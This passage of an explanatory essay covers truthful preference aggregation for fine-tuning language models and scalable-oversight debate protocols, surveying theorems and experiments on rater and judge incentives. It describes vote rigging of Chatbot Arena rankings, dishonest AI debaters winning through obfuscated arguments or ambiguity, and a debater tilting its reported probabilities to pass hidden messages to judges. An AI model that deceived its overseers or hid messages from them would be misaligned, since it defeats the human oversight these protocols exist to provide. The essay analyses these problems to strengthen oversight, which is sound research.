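where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the answer's features, such as its brevity or warmth, and $\theta_i$ says how much the rater cares about each one. An honest rater's clicks follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true $\theta_i$. A strategic rater picks a false $\theta_i$ and clicks as someone with those tastes would. Raters receive no payment in this model and care only about the trained model's behaviour. The developer wants the highest average value across raters.

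Kleine Buening and colleagues show with small examples that two existing methods reward lying. One adds up the raters' estimated values. Suppose the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

| First rater's report | Total for A | Total for B | Chosen answer | True value to first rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
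| Honest: indifferent to warmth | 1.0 | 0.75 | A | 0.5 |
| False: dislikes warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 |

The second method, MaxMin-RLHF, is designed to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater. A rater can gain from a similar lie here, by claiming that the answer they like less would have no value to them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example like the following to prove that a single lying rater can destroy almost all the value to raters. Suppose ten raters each value Answer A's plain language at 1 point. An eleventh wants the model to mention a certain brand and values this at 0.1 points. Answer B mentions the brand once and is full of emojis, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater consistently chooses answers with emojis, as though emojis were worth 11 points, B beats A by 11 to 10, and the raters' true total falls from 10 points to 0.1. In the paper's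 example, the honest raters' preferences are so weak that one exaggerated preference outweighs all of them together, so it describes the worst case rather than a typical one.

### What it costs to rule out lying

According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, in the worst case any strategy-proof training method with $k$ raters delivers at most $1/k$ of the best achievable total, or 1% with 100 raters.

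The proof turns a training problem into an election. It takes one prompt and gives every possible answer its own feature, so that a rater can rank the answers in any order. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategy-proof training method would then also be a strategy-proof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, any such rule that doesn't use chance must either always follow one particular voter or limit the possible winners to at most two options.

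Both kinds of rule can produce very poor results. If the developer always follows one rater, that rater may love an answer that everyone else ranks last, even though all $k$ raters would be happy or nearly happy with another. Total satisfaction is then about 1 instead of $k$. If the rule only ever chooses between two fixed answers, everyone might prefer a third.

For methods that use chance, the proof relies on a later theorem by Gibbard. The theorem, as stated in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), is that every strategy-proof voting rule that uses chance is a lottery over "unilateral" rules, which depend on only one voter, and "duple" rules, which have only two possible outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues imagine raters who each have a different favourite but all share a second choice that they like almost as much. A lottery over unilateral and duple rules hardly ever picks that shared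 second choice.

The argument for methods without chance seems sound, and it needs only three possible answers. The argument for methods with chance is weaker, partly because it needs more possible answers than raters. With three answers and 1,000 raters, a developer could ignore the raters and pick an answer at random. Nobody can manipulate that pick, and on average it gets at least a third of the best total, far more than a thousandth, provided nobody values an answer below zero.

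The other weakness is that Gibbard's theorem applies to voting rules in which voters submit rankings and honesty is best for them however strongly they prefer one outcome to another. The proof assigns only one set of preference strengths to each ranking, so the voting rule it constructs might not meet that condition. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) write in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that identifying the full range of strategy-proof lotteries for people who weigh outcomes by strength of preference is a long-standing open problem. This part of the proof may therefore need a stronger theorem than Gibbard's.

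The limit applies when raters could rank the answers in any order. The three raters choosing a length had single-peaked preferences, which rule out some orders, and the median gave them a good result without rewarding lies.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to models with many features, in a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of tastes that makes a rater's clicks most probable.) It has four steps:

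1. Estimate each rater's tastes $\theta_i$ separately from that rater's clicks.
2. Draw a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' tastes, and repeat this for every combination of tastes within the margins.
4. Judge each possible model by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model that does best.

The method assumes that the developer can set every feature independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them longer. The best model then maximizes every feature with a positive median and minimizes every feature with a negative one. With unlimited data, this amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. If a rater likes warmth but the median rater doesn't, claiming to love it won't change the result, and claiming to dislike it can only hurt the rater, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

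With limited data, estimation errors can push a median across zero and create small opportunities to gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ can gain no more than

$$\text{constant} \times \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa_i$ is large if the pairs shown to the rater reveal little about some of the behaviours the model could learn. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater roughly halves this limit. But the limit on the loss to the group includes a term that grows with $k$, so doubling the number of raters takes about four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep that term steady.

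The assumption about independent features is hard to meet. Stanford points out that a very helpful answer may unavoidably carry some risk of harm, in which case a developer can't settle helpfulness and harmlessness by separate votes.

The claim that the method approaches the best possible model as raters and data increase also needs a qualification, because it relies on a lemma that the median of many raters' tastes approaches their average. This is true if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 30% of raters value a feature at 10 points and the other 70% value it at −1. The average is 2.3 and the median is −1, however many raters the developer hires. The method would therefore remove a feature that benefits raters overall.

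### Can honest voting be made obvious?

Using the median of the raters' reports makes honesty a dominant strategy but not an obviously dominant one, because the best outcome of lying can be better than the worst outcome of honesty. Suppose one of three raters wants the result to be 2. If that rater honestly reports 2, the other two might both report 9, and the result is 9. If the rater lies and reports 9, the other two might both report 2, and the result is 2.

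Rearranging the questions can't fix this. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016, *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*) prove that with three or more voters, no procedure can produce the median and make honesty obviously dominant. The first voter to answer can't settle the result alone, so the worst case after an honest answer is always that everyone else disagrees.

Majority votes between two options fail for the same reason. The only supermajority rule that passes is unanimity, where a change goes ahead only if everyone agrees. A reviewer who objects can block the change for certain, and one who approves risks nothing by saying so, because the worst outcome is that someone else blocks it. A developer could use this rule to let any one of a few reviewers veto a new behaviour, though a single stubborn reviewer could then block everything.

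For a choice along a scale, Bade and Gonczarowski describe exactly what is possible. If the procedure has to choose a setting that everybody agrees on whenever there is one, it must be a "dictatorship with safeguards against extremism". (They allow a small exception that lets other people decide between neighbouring settings.) One person chooses freely from a middle range, and others can limit moves beyond it. With a middle range of 4 to 7, the procedure for answer length could work like this:

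1. The dictator picks any length from 4 to 7, which ends the procedure, or asks to go higher or lower.
2. If the dictator asks to go higher, the length starts at 7 and rises one step at a time. At each step, any of the three raters can stop it.
3. If the dictator asks to go lower, the length starts at 4 and falls in the same way.

Suppose the length is rising and stands at 7. A rater who wants 9 can stop now and get 7, or continue with a plan to stop at 9 and get something from 7 to 9. Continuing is obviously at least as good. A rater who wants 2 should obviously stop, because any further increase moves the length further from 2. As in the ascending auction, raters can see this without guessing what the others want.

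### Letting one rater decide

The simplest way to avoid favouring a particular dictator is to draw one at random. Under random dictatorship, the person drawn gets their favourite outcome, so they have no reason to lie, and nobody else's answer affects the result.

For honesty to be obviously dominant, the developer has to draw a rater before collecting reports. If all the raters report first, an honest rater might lose the draw to someone with opposite tastes, which is worse for them than lying and losing it to someone with identical tastes. Honesty is then still dominant, but not obviously dominant by Li's test. If the developer draws first and tells the rater, the rater only has to choose from a menu.

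The next table compares the methods for the raters who want lengths of 2, 5 and 9. The last column shows the sum of the distances between the result and each rater's preferred length, averaged over the draw.

| Method | Possible results | Average total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 7.0 |
| Random dictator with safeguards at 4 and 7 | 4, 5 or 7 | 8.0 |
| Random dictator | 2, 5 or 9 | 9.3 |

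In this example, the safeguards recover more than half of what the developer loses by giving up the median, and honest reporting is still the obviously best strategy. But the developer has to know in advance which settings count as extreme.

Random dictatorship does worst when a few people care a great deal and most people mildly disagree with them. Suppose nine of ten raters each gain 1 point if the model jokes about illness, and the other loses 20. Leaving the jokes out is better overall, but random dictatorship includes them nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove there is no limit to how badly random dictatorship can do in such cases.

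Random dictatorship did much better with real preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from four datasets of choices: who should get a kidney, where donated food should go, how to resolve trolley problems, and which of a language model's responses is better (2,387 people). Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total, because none of the datasets had a small group with intense preferences opposed by a majority with mild ones. Some people still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but this also happened under standard RLHF and under the method that maximised the total.

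A developer can train a single model that answers with some randomness instead of training one for each rater and drawing one of them at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their setting, the single model can give each person the same expected benefit as the lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. If 70% of raters would choose the plain letter, the model could write a plain letter about 70% of the time.

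They also find that ordinary RLHF already works much like this under certain conditions. The trained model must choose between the same kinds of pairs that the raters saw, and it must choose at random with the probabilities it learned. Each click for A then makes A more likely, so raters have no reason to click on the answer they like less. (A rater who only slightly prefers A can still gain by clicking A every time, when honest clicks would sometimes go to B.)

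This result is compatible with the Borda example because the two concern different uses of the same clicks. The Borda example assumed that the developer pushes the model towards the highest-scoring of many answers. That is closer to what developers usually do, and it makes lies about C and D useful to a rater who wants B. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a fixed list of features captures everything people care about.

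Raters can't check which of these methods the developer uses, so a rater who doubts that it takes the median may exaggerate in case it takes the average.

### Charging people for their influence

A developer can also charge people for the effect they have on others. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a company that trains one shared model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that describes its preferences. The company then maximises the groups' total value, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

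Without payments, this encourages groups to overstate their differences. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group likes some outputs more than others and sees at least a little value in all of them, it can gain by understating how much it values its least favourite output, whatever the other groups report.

Their remedy extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their presence causes the others. Suppose three hospitals share a model that can specialise in surgery or children's medicine. The first hospital values the surgical version at $50,000. The second and third value the paediatric version at $30,000 and $10,000. Surgery wins by $50,000 to $40,000, and the first hospital pays $40,000, which is what the other two lose. The second hospital could change the result by claiming a value of $45,000, but it would then pay $40,000 for a version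 worth $30,000 to it.

Sun and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a dominant strategy under their version, and approximately dominant when the reports contain errors. In their experiments with real language models, misreporting was advantageous without the charges, and the mechanism made honesty worthwhile.

Honesty is dominant here but not obviously so. Li's students made large errors in the second-price sealed-bid auction, which is the simplest VCG mechanism. Ordinary raters, unlike hospitals, couldn't hire someone to study the rules. Raters also expect the platform to pay them rather than charge them for their opinions. The developer would have to put a dollar value on each rater's preferences and work out what model it would have trained without that rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

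### Giving accurate raters more weight

If the developer eventually learns the right answers, it can reward honest raters with more influence over the model. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies a platform that collects judgements in rounds. Its main example is a navigation app that asks drivers which of two descriptions of the traffic is right. Each driver reports a probability, and the platform trains its model on a weighted average of these reports. It later checks which description was right and gives more weight to the drivers who were more accurate.

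Drivers in this model want influence or pay over the long run, and may exaggerate to get it. Hao and Duan compare them with weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain so that their forecast counts for more. They prove that their way of adjusting the weights keeps drivers honest, and that the platform's total shortfall, or "regret", after $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, falling tenfold between round 100 and round 10,000. The same rate holds in an extended version where the platform hears from only one driver per round.

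The median keeps raters honest but does worse here. Its shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ because it never gives full weight to the most accurate rater. It suits questions about what people want, where each rater's opinion should count equally, but on questions of fact a developer would rather rely on the raters who tend to be right.

The scheme depends on being able to check reports against the truth. Hao and Duan can assume this because road sensors provide a check. California, for example, has nearly 40,000 of them, and their data reach outside platforms after a delay. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such source of truth, and there is none for judging condolence letters either.

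The scheme also seems less suited to raters who want to steer the model. Someone who cares about one topic could answer honestly on everything else until their answers carry more weight, then lie about that topic. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which deals with feedback from unvetted ordinary users, proposes a weighting method with the same weakness. The developer shows a user answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This can identify careless users, but a careful user who wants to steer the model would pass.

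### Is one vote worth a lie?

None of these papers measured how often paid raters try to steer a model. The closest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested how many dishonest votes it would take to move a model up the ranking. The researchers ran their attacks on a copy of the ranking, built from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, to avoid corrupting the real one.

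A few hundred new votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The most efficient attacks also used votes on pairs that didn't include the favoured model, much as the third rater in the Borda example promoted B by lying about C and D. The defences the researchers tried did not solve the problem.

The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried one out. A company has a commercial reason to want a higher rank, and it can cast many votes. A paid rater usually has no such motive and can't cast many votes. If 1,000 raters report their preferred answer length and the developer takes the average, a rater who wants 5 but reports 1 lowers the average by 0.004. In a majority vote with 1,000 other raters, one vote breaks a tie about 2.5% of the time if each of the others is equally likely to choose either side. If each is 55% likely to choose one particular side,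 the chance falls to about 1 in 6,000.

Lying for such a small effect makes sense only if it doesn't reduce the rater's pay, as under a flat fee. Even then many people won't bother, and most of Gao and colleagues' participants on a flat fee didn't. Checks make lying cost money. Under the audit bonus described earlier, which checks 5% of items and pays $13.33 per match, a rater who expects to match the panel 80% of the time loses about 40 cents on average for each false answer.

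Specialists are a more serious concern. If only three cancer doctors rate a model's answers about chemotherapy, each supplies a third of the evidence, and they may have strong professional opinions about what patients should hear. Few other people can check their ratings. For these topics, a developer has good reason to hire more specialists from different institutions and to limit how many ratings come from any one specialist.

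## What must a human judge report in debate and amplification?

Hiring more specialists helps only while specialists can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight methods are ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't judge well unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue and a human judge decides which one won. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, AI systems answer those, and the person combines the answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) after trying to understand amplification better. Both methods still depend on human reports, but these are usually easier to give than a verdict on the whole answer.

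### One question, two protocols

Suppose a patient takes one medicine and asks whether it is safe to add another. A debate could go like this:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the question.
2. Each states an answer. Alice says the combination is safe, and Bob says it isn't.
3. They take turns making short statements. Bob argues that the same liver enzyme breaks down both medicines, so one could build up in the blood. Alice replies that a trial measured this and found no build-up. Bob objects that the trial used half this patient's dose.
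4. Alice shows the page that gives the trial's dose, which matches the patient's.
5. The judge reports that Alice won. This is the only human report in the debate.

Debate is a zero-sum game, and training makes each debater better at winning. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick whoever said "the most useful true thing". They hope lying will be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the debaters' best strategy. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. The developer can also train a second model to predict the judges' verdicts and let it decide most debates, so each human verdict may influence many others.

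Amplification asks people for more:

1. A person receives the same question and reports a list of smaller ones. Does one enzyme break down both medicines? How much does the second raise the level of the first? What level is dangerous?
2. An AI system answers these, splitting them further if necessary. If a question is small enough, a person can answer it directly, which is another report.
3. The person combines the answers and reports a conclusion.
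4. The developer trains the system to reach that conclusion straight away, and trains other models to imitate how the person split the question and combined the answers.

In amplification, the model learns to imitate the human's reports, whereas a verdict in a debate only rewards one side. Standard amplification also has no opposing debater looking for mistakes, although Irving and colleagues suggest training the question-asking part of the system to expose inconsistent answers.

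### Smaller judgements

A debate can be short because the debaters follow only one line of disagreement. Suppose the question is how many of 1,024 patient records mention a bad reaction. Alice says 37, with 20 in the first half of the records and 17 in the second. If her total is wrong, at least one of these numbers is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After ten splits they disagree about a single record. The judge only has to read that record and check ten additions. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. They also prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take impossibly long.

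Smaller judgements could also reduce the bonus needed to make honest reporting worthwhile. In the earlier audit example, with 5% of items checked, a bonus of $13.33 per match was needed to cover 20 cents' worth of reading. If checking the trial's dose takes only 2 cents' worth of effort and raises the chance of a match from 50% to 95%, a bonus of 89 cents is enough at the same audit rate. This saving disappears if the judge has to read a long debate to understand why the dose matters.

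Debate judges can also misunderstand their task, because an honest answer to "Who won?" can differ from an honest answer to "What is the best answer?" Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points, even if the others still look convincing. In their holiday example, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. If Alice then changes her answer to Hawaii, Bob should win, even if the judge now likes Hawaii best. The developer therefore has to make clear which question the judge is answering.

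### The debaters' incentives and the judge's

Debate rewards honesty only if judges' verdicts favour the honest debater. Suppose the honest debater wins 80% of debates in front of careful judges. If 40% of verdicts were random instead, the honest debater would still win 68%. But if 40% of judges picked the answer they think the developer wants, and that answer was false, the honest debater would win only 48%, and training would start to favour the false answer. Debaters also choose their own answers, so both may learn to give the one that judges think the developer wants. Neither would then have a reason to attack it, and the judge may never hear the case against it.

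Irving and colleagues discuss human judges at length as a source of error. They worry that people believe arguments whose conclusions they already accept, fail to follow technical debates, or can't combine several lines of evidence. Their remedies include majority votes, better instructions, practice, and giving more weight to people who judge well. None of these remedies addresses what a judge stands to gain from a verdict. Their first experiment avoided the issue because the judge was a program. It had to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when two debaters chose them. The questions about debate in AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* also concern the AI systems' incentives, not the judge's. They include what information a debater would choose to reveal and how it might behave if it knew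 it was in training.

It is reasonable to assume that a human judge wants the truth. A developer can choose its judges, explain the purpose to them, pay them a flat fee and replace those who don't care. Debate tries to work without assuming that the debaters want the truth, because nobody knows how to give an AI system that goal reliably. Expecting a well-chosen employee to try to answer correctly is a much weaker assumption. If the judge is another AI system, assuming that it wants the truth is again a strong assumption.

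The assumption is less likely to hold for debates at the scale of ordinary rating work. Those judges might have the same time limits, reviewers and worries about their next contract as other raters. Debate may even make their shortcuts more harmful, because training rewards debaters for whatever sways the verdict. For example, if tired judges favour longer speeches, debaters will learn to give them.

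Paying judges to be accurate would address only part of the problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) offered judges a bonus for the right verdict, but manipulative rhetoric still shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

### When nobody can find the false step

A debate can also fail when the judge is honest and makes no mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with the product of two large primes, a number hundreds of digits long. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which no known method can find in a reasonable time.

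Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. He picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and they continue until one possible factor is left. The judge checks whether it divides the number. Unless Bob has been extremely lucky, it doesn't, so the judge correctly reports that Alice's last claim is true, and Alice wins although her answer is wrong.

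In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones, and neither debater can find the mistake. AISI recounts that this came up in early studies OpenAI ran with human debaters. Better pay for judges would not have helped in the prime example, because the judge's report was already honest and correct.

### What the theorems require of people

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to one step, and a person checks only that step. Alice can no longer hide a false claim behind an impossible search, because she would have to write out every division herself. The number of human checks stays the same however long the argument is, and an honest debater needs little more computing power than it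 takes to answer the question. But the method works only for arguments that people could check in full, given enough time.

The simpler of their two main results treats a person's judgement as a fixed rule that always gives the same answer to the same question. The theorem counts that answer as correct by definition, so it does not account for a judge who was tired or wanted to please someone.

Their other result allows answers to vary. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because its methods are clearly flawed. Alice must state the probability that a person would agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If Bob objects, the developer asks multiple raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The theorem also requires that the whole argument not be too sensitive to human judgement. If the chance of a "yes" changes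 by at most $\varepsilon$ on every question, the chance that the whole argument ends in "yes" must change by less than $K\varepsilon$, for some constant $K$.

The number of human answers needed is large, though it depends on $K$ and not on the length of the argument. With $K=1$, Bob wins the formal protocol if the share differs from Alice's estimate by about 0.17 percentage points or more. Measuring the share that precisely takes around 20 million answers to one question. These constants come from a worst-case proof, and a practical version would have to accept a much rougher estimate.

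The share shows how far raters disagree, not how sure they are. If every rater is 60% sure that the study is flawed and honestly answers "yes", the share is 100%. The theorem also requires raters' answers to be independent, which would rule out a bonus for agreeing with the majority. Alice could learn to predict the answers that such a bonus produces, but the protocol would then test her argument against whatever answers raters find profitable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people answer some questions wrongly.

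Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, doesn't require Alice to write everything out. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice states an answer, and Bob states how likely it is to be true.
2. Alice splits her case into smaller claims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks the claim whose probability looks most wrong to her and says whether it is too high or too low.
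4. They repeat this for the chosen claim. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities contradict his previous one in the direction she named.
5. In the last round, a person answers the remaining question with yes or no, and Alice gains if Bob's probability was off in the direction she named.

In the prime example, suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while remaining certain that one is false. Alice can't find the false one either, so she can't show that any of his numbers is far off, and hiding the mistake gains her very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power.

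An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if her argument is stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, for some modest number $\rho$. For example, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4. In a proof with 12 steps that all have to be right, $\rho$ is 12. If each part has a 2% chance of being wrong, the first conclusion fails at most 8% of the time and the second up to 24%. The protocol may reject a correct argument that is unstable, but it doesn't need stability to catch a false one. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the version of July 2026 corrects it.)

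A single human answer can greatly change the total reward, because rewards grow from round to round so that a late exposure outweighs everything before it. With $\rho=4$ and a depth of five, the proof guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/4,096, while the last answer can move the total by up to 1. If the judge misreports 1% of the time, a prover who follows the proof's strategy against an honest estimator loses about 0.01 on average in the last round, about 40 times her guaranteed reward. The prover could avoid part of this loss by not challenging estimates that look right, but the proof doesn't cover a judge who misreports.

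| Protocol | What people report | What the theorem assumes about the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Which debater won | A fixed, quick procedure produces the verdict |
| Doubly-efficient, fixed answers | Whether one disputed step is right | The answer is always correct |
| Doubly-efficient, varying answers | Many yes-or-no answers about one disputed step | The answers are independent, and small shifts in them have a limited effect on the conclusion |
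| Prover-estimator | Yes or no to the last question | The answer is always correct, and a true argument must also be stable to win |

None of these theorems covers a person who could gain by giving one answer rather than another. AISI's open problems include two relevant experiments: running prover-estimator debate with human participants, and testing how much small changes affect oversight protocols in practice.

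### Designing the judge's side

The proposal below combines tools from the earlier sections and is meant to give debate judges a reason to be honest. No published experiment seems to have tested the whole combination.

The judge in the medicine debate would answer "Did the trial use at least this patient's dose?" rather than "Is the combination safe?" or "Who argued better?" Software could then work out the winner, so the judge wouldn't need to know the rules of debate. A narrow question can still be ambiguous, and AISI notes that dishonest debaters in OpenAI's early studies sometimes won with ambiguous language. One remedy is cross-examination, in which a separate copy of the debater, with no access to the rest of the debate, has to explain what a statement meant. Another problem with a narrow question is that the judge could answer correctly about a dose that turns out to be irrelevant.

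The judge's pay would depend on a choice between a "yes" ticket and a "no" ticket, as in the pharmacist example. Prover-estimator debate offers a way to learn a little more. Suppose Bob gives the claim a 70% chance and Alice says this is too low. The developer could let the judge choose between the "yes" ticket and a lottery that pays the same prize with a 70% chance. A judge who thinks the claim is 90% likely does best to take the ticket, and so sides with Alice without stating a probability. But seeing Bob's number might pull the judge's own opinion towards it. The published theorem also wouldn't apply directly, because in it Alice's reward depends on a yes-or-no answer.

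A panel would audit a random sample of these claims and should look up the trial itself, not just reread the debate. Otherwise a judge who notices a rhetorical trick but expects the panel to fall for it earns more by misreporting. For some claims there may be nothing to look up, so the panel can only add its own guess to the judge's.

The developer also needs to check the original question occasionally to see whether the debates are reaching the right conclusions, but it shouldn't base the judge's pay on these checks. If the trial did use the right dose but the combination is unsafe for another reason, a judge who honestly answered "yes" would lose the bonus. Judges would learn to answer the narrow question based on how they expect the broad one to be answered.

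Finally, the judge shouldn't know which answer the developer prefers. The developer can shuffle the debaters' names and speaking order, and hide which model produced which answer. Judges may still guess the preferred answer, particularly if one answer would embarrass the company, and debaters could give them hints. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a similar channel in the doubly-efficient protocol. They show that one debater, Alice, can pass on information unrelated to the question by tilting the probabilities she reports by amounts too small to make her lose the debate. The amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Comparing her reports across several rounds makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. If judges reward the developer's preferred answer, debaters have a reason to use such a channel to tell them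 which one it is.

Honest answers to small questions can still combine into a wrong answer. Suppose a treatment has ten possible side effects, each of which harms 1 patient in 200. Ten judges each look at one side effect and honestly report that its risk is small enough to ignore. If the side effects are independent, about 1 patient in 20 will suffer at least one of them, which may well be too many. In amplification, the person who combines the answers has to notice this. In debate, Bob can object only if the protocol lets him challenge how Alice combined her claims, as well as the claims themselves. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether following one line of argument works in general when a conclusion depends on many pieces of evidence.

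### Measuring whether the truth pays

Researchers have usually compared oversight protocols by measuring how often the judge reaches the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think this is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI system says. Current models mostly choose to argue for the right answer, so the judge would nearly always be right even though the protocol provides no oversight.

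Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares what an AI system would earn by arguing for the truth with what it would earn by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}.$$

$p_{\top}$ is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, so the system gets a slightly higher reward for arguing for the truth. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so the system has no incentive to be truthful.

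In a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems, debate did better on this measure than the other protocols tested. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI system that argues for one answer, was the weakest and did worse than letting the judge decide alone. The judge was a small language model, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers instructed other models to argue for true or false answers. The results therefore depend on how closely a model told to lie resembles one that lies without being told to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

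The agent score difference is calculated from the probabilities the judge reports, which may differ from what the judge believes. In a debate where both sides speak at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side the system takes, so the two probabilities add up to 1. A judge who reports 80% for the true answer produces a difference of 1.39. If the judge still believes 80% but cautiously reports 71%, as the students who saw their chances of a prize tended to do, the difference falls to 0.90. The protocol then looks worse even though the debaters' arguments and the judge's opinion have not changed.

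Exaggeration has the opposite effect. To avoid infinite values, the benchmark mostly uses another version of the measure, equal to $2(p_{\top} - p_{\bot})$. Suppose a well-calibrated judge is 80% sure of one side in each of five debates, and is right in four of them. With honest reports, the measure averages 0.72. If the judge claims to be certain every time, it rises to 1.2. Paying raters in proportion to their stated confidence has the same flaw. A protocol that pushed its judges into false certainty could look better at rewarding truthful AI systems. The benchmark also scores the judge separately with a proper scoring rule, and in this example the exaggeration would lower that score from −0.32 to −0.40. A developer who tests protocols on people would need both scores and a way to find out what the judges really think.

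## What have experiments with human judges found?

Researchers who test debate on people usually pick questions with known answers, so they can count how often judges are right. They can't measure how often judges report honestly, because only the judges know what they believe. What we can learn about honest reporting from these experiments depends on what the judges stood to gain, which some papers mention only in a caption or an appendix.

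### Early debates between people

In OpenAI's early trials, both the judges and the debaters were people. To stop debaters from winning with ambiguous language, Barnes and Christiano (2020) proposed cross-examination, which depends on questioning a saved copy of the debater. This isn't possible with human debaters, and AISI notes that more recent experiments with people haven't used it.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts. Neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

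### Judging a story without reading it

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with questions from the same set. The judge saw a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story. Two debaters who had the story each argued for a different answer and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could then end the debate or ask questions and continue. The 19 participants included 12 students from New York University's debating team and six of the researchers.

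Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers began the debates in February and added consultancy only in June.

The judges earned an hourly wage whatever their verdict. They also received a score, and a leaderboard ranked them by their average:

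$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

Here $p$ is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. With no extra rounds, certainty in the correct answer scores 0 and reporting 50% scores −1. A judge who is 80% sure averages −0.72 by reporting 80%, −0.92 by reporting 95%, and −0.76 by reporting 70%. This is a proper scoring rule, so honesty is best for a judge who wants the highest average score. Honesty isn't obviously best, because an honest report of 80% scores −2.32 if the other answer is correct, while reporting 50% guarantees −1.

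While choosing a probability, judges saw a bar chart of the score they would get if each answer turned out to be correct. Danz and colleagues' students misreported more when they had this kind of information, often by moving towards 50%. In debates between people, Michael and colleagues' judges were also too cautious when their confidence was below 90%, but they were overconfident above that. The caution could be a hedge against a bad score, and the overconfidence could come from competing on the leaderboard. A judge who is 80% sure in each of five debates, but claims near-certainty every time, has a 33% chance of an almost perfect average. But honest people also misjudge their own certainty, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

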